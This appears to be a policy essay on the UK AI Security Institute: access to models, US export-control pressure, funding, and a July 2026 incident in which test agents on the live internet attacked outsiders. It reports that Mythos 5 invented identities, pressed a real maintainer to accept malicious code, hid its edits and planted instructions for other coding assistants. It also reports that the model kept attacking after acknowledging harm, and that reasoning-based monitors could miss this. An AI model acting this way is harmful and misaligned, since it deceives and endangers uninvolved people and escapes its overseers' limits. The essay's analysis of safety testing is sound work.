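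Defenders of the voluntary system can point to the dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding in tests before release. A critic could answer that an institute that needs a company's permission to test its models will be tempted to go easy on that company. After July, the institute published two detailed accounts of bad behaviour by Anthropic's best model, which is some evidence against this. Anthropic cooperated with both, though, so we still don't know what the institute would do if a company objected.

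### Washington takes control of access

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

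By mid-July, officials were also choosing which companies could use the newest models, according to two people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through programmes that gave selected organisations early access for cyber defence. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. That may be legally accurate, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products for nearly three weeks will probably treat a request as an order.

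The framework remains secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised it in early August and previewed it to the leading companies. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* cited reports that the administration did not plan to publish it, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported the same position in November.

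Keeping the test tasks secret is reasonable, but hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. Outsiders can't tell what result would delay a model, who decides, or whether every company faces the same standard. The UK institute publishes its methods and scores while keeping many of its tasks private, so a government can disclose its procedure and still protect the tasks.

In late September the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to secure American systems before it shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations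 without sending it to the institute. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration reversed the request on about 11 October, 17 days after the request became public. The institute's quickest round of testing took less time than that, so the institute could have missed the whole period in which its advice would have helped. The loss was in timing, since the institute still included Mythos 5.1 in a study it published on 23 October.

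A British law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make an American company defy the US government. The company could most easily obey both governments by delaying the model's release in Britain. A law would help most if a developer lost interest in cooperating, but nobody has yet shown that a test was missed for that reason.

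### Money without power

The British government has committed about £360 million to its institute. The institute reports spending £66 million a year, and at that rate the money would last about five and a half years. The US centre has about $10 million for 2026. At $1.30 to the pound, the British institute spends more than eight times as much a year.

If each specialist costs $300,000 a year in salary, office and equipment, the US centre's $10 million would pay for 33 people for a year and leave nothing for computing. The centre can borrow expertise from larger agencies. It also belongs to the department that forced Anthropic's models off the market, and companies find the US government hard to refuse. The better-funded institute relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. Neither institute has both the staff to judge a model thoroughly and the power to act on its judgement.

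The UK institute is trying to gain influence through standards. On 22 September the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. Three weeks later the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it considers most urgent. The institute hopes that developers and other experts will help establish best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

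The institute's guidance resembles the British "menu" of safety policies from 2023, which companies could follow or ignore, but its subject is better suited to 2026. The institute argues that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. A test shortly before release comes too late for those risks. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as covering gaps in training and evaluation. A standard could also outlast a dispute over access, because a bank or government department could write it into a contract.

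The institute could do a lot to settle the doubt about access by publishing a record for every major model. The record would show when the institute received the model, when the developer released it, which features the institute could not examine, and how many of its serious findings the developer fixed before release. If the institute regularly gets four weeks with a model before release and companies fix nearly everything it finds, voluntary access is working. If models often arrive late or companies release them with serious findings unresolved, ministers would have a strong case for legislation.

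### Ten runs on the live internet

In July 2026 the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. The staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common among evaluators at the time.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the staff running the test began reading the agent's records. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They stopped the related tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

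A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, all on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a total of 44 runs.

One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions in a single sustained effort. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the malicious code. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people and planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. GPT-5.6 Sol used accounts with outside services and briefly put attack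 code on a publicly accessible server, though OpenAI (2026) found no evidence that anyone's system connected to it.

The ten runs that left the exercise were not all independent, and some might have stayed within bounds if an earlier one had. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, along with accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a credential that another company's agent had left in the open.

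A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success. It identified several causes:

- The agents kept looking for a way to finish a hard task, and some of the ways they found involved deceiving people.
- Mistakes in the instructions for some runs implied that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.
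- The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough.
- Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.
- The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but didn't explain what they could do on the internet or forbid them to deceive people.

The institute had some warning. In April, according to UK AISI, an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator. The UK government, however, had reported in December 2025 that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The lack of such behaviour in weaker models was poor evidence about stronger ones, especially since the institute was giving the stronger models harder tasks.

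Private testers made similar mistakes, so handing the tests to companies would not have kept the agents off the internet. The security company Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website, which the model broke into. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into outsiders' systems during tests built by one partner. One case dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August. The UK institute, by comparison, found its own incident within three days of the first unsanctioned action.

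### Why Mythos 5 continued

The obvious excuse for Mythos 5's attacks on people is that it took everyone it met to be part of the exercise. In the records, it called the people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this excuse for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software regularly replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. Some suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and others stated it outright. The researchers then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

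After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 4 to 30 per cent. An operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

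The model's explanations were also biased toward the conclusion that the target was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is finishing the task. The term describes a bias in the model's written reasoning, not a wish that anyone has found inside the model. The researchers had little information about the training that might have produced this bias.

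They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
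| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because something blocked it, so a more skilful model with the same tendencies might have carried on. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring unless it behaved well because it recognised the test. Anthropic's newer models considered that they might be in a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2 per cent of runs.

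Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a similar reason. In 89 per cent of runs, it reasoned that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but it might behave differently on a real network.

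### A security failure and an alignment failure

Two things had to go wrong for an outsider to be at risk. An agent had to try something outside the exercise, and the environment had to let it. If *a* is the chance of the first in a run and *b* is the chance of the second once the agent tries, then

*P*(unsanctioned action reaches an outsider) = *a* × *b*.

In July, the chance that an attempt to reach an outsider would succeed (*b*) was close to 1 because the network was open. Mythos 5 made such an attempt in 9 of 43 runs, so the chance of an attempt in each run (*a*) was about 0.21. Network controls that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would have cut the expected number of runs that reached an outsider from nine to about 0.09. If the model had tried in only 1 per cent of runs, the expected number would have been about 0.43, even with the network open. Either change would probably have prevented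 the incident, so it makes sense to call it both a security failure and an alignment failure.

The institute controlled only the first of these. It can block a connection, but only Anthropic can retrain Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company itself considered the model's behaviour severe. People who blame the testers' choices are therefore right about what the institute could have done. Their case is weaker if they conclude that the model only did as it was told, because in the follow-up it attacked even when it could answer correctly that a real person would suffer.

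The two failures also affect each other. A capable agent looks for gaps, so *b* may rise as models improve even if nobody changes the network. A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning can miss an attack if the agent wrongly describes the victim as simulated. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident. Hard limits on where an agent can connect don't depend on its written reasoning.

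### Two months of repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

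These are sensible repairs to the weaknesses the institute had found, but they don't guarantee that it will configure every test correctly. The faulty router in Zero Energy was a configuration mistake, although it involved routes inside the exercise.

Defenders can fairly say that the institute caught the problem itself, told the public within a week and then published an investigation that other evaluators can use. Critics can reply that its general security monitoring detected the problem only because an agent happened to use Tor, three days into the misbehaviour. OpenAI did not learn that its model was involved until 3 August, six days after the alert. The company has since begun to review its terms for outside testers, including when they may lower safeguards or connect a model to the internet. The institute could therefore lose some of the access it depends on if there is a second incident.

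The July incident also provides little evidence of whether the institute could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Its testers work with versions of models that have fewer safeguards, and it holds a large collection of working attacks on companies' products, both of which would be worth stealing. Understandably, the institute has not published enough about its defences against intruders for outsiders to judge them.

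METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, agreed to review the July runs independently. By October, the institute was giving METR the transcripts and access it needed. METR does not appear to have published its review yet. The review will be especially useful because METR is also receiving transcripts of the incidents that Anthropic found, and can compare the institute's precautions with those of a private tester.

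A controlled repeat of the July test would provide better evidence than any review of documents. The institute could recreate the same conditions behind its new controls, add decoy "outsiders" that it owns, and count how often an agent reaches one. If none did in 300 runs, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent. Mythos 5 should be one of the models, since the controls are tested only when a model tries to get out.

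### Institutes and cyber agencies

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, protected networks long before the government had an AI institute. It already helps the institute with scenarios, ranges and containment, so it is reasonable to ask whether the NCSC should do the work itself.

| Task | UK institute | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | Negotiates access and runs the tests | Suggests realistic attacks |
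| Safeguards | Looks for jailbreaks | Works with the institute on reporting flaws |
| Real attacks | Little direct role | Tracks incidents and warns victims |
| Advice to organisations | Refers them to the NCSC | Publishes guidance and runs a warning service |
| Model behaviour and alignment | Runs experiments and funds research | No comparable programme |

The two bodies overlap most on containment. After July the institute published its own lessons on running dangerous tests, and the Australian government's cyber agency offers guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. Cyber agencies routinely build isolated networks, so an AI institute has little reason to develop its own methods for doing so. Responsibilities are less clearly divided in the United States. The US centre wrote its guidance on agent incidents with the NSA and the cyber agency CISA, the White House's cyber office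 intervened over British access, and the administration has launched a separate clearinghouse for software flaws.

Moving all the testing to a cyber agency would create other problems. A company may be more reluctant to give an unreleased model to an intelligence agency that could use it for its own operations. Such an agency also has more reasons to keep results secret, whereas the institute publishes scores that outsiders can use to check the government's warnings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise the institute for recruiting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and some of those staff might not want to work for an intelligence agency.

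The July incident is the best argument for keeping the two kinds of expertise separate but close. A cyber agency would probably have closed the network sooner, but it would have been much less likely to spend three months finding out why Mythos 5 could correctly identify a victim and attack anyway. That question arose from a hacking test, and a team that only scored the hacking might have considered the answer outside its job.

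Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access and develop roles that nobody else is filling. It could help British companies that test AI become trusted suppliers, certified by an accreditation body, and it could lead research on verifying agreements and tracing agents' actions. They argue that it could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also warn against overloading its staff, for example by turning it into a research funder. The institute already runs grants, so following their advice strictly would mean cutting some of its work as well as adding to it.

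A certification role could weaken the institute if it drew the institute's best testers away from frontier models, which few other public bodies can examine. Containment and incident response look easier to share. The NCSC could approve the network for each high-risk test and have the authority to stop the test, while the institute chose the experiment and interpreted the result.

Comparing Britain with France could help show whether this separation is worthwhile, because France's AI institute already involves the national cyber agency. Over the next two years, the two governments could compare how many unreleased models each institute receives, how long it has them, and how quickly its warnings reach the organisations at risk. If companies share models just as readily with the French institute and its warnings arrive sooner, Britain would have good reason to move its cyber testing closer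 to the NCSC.
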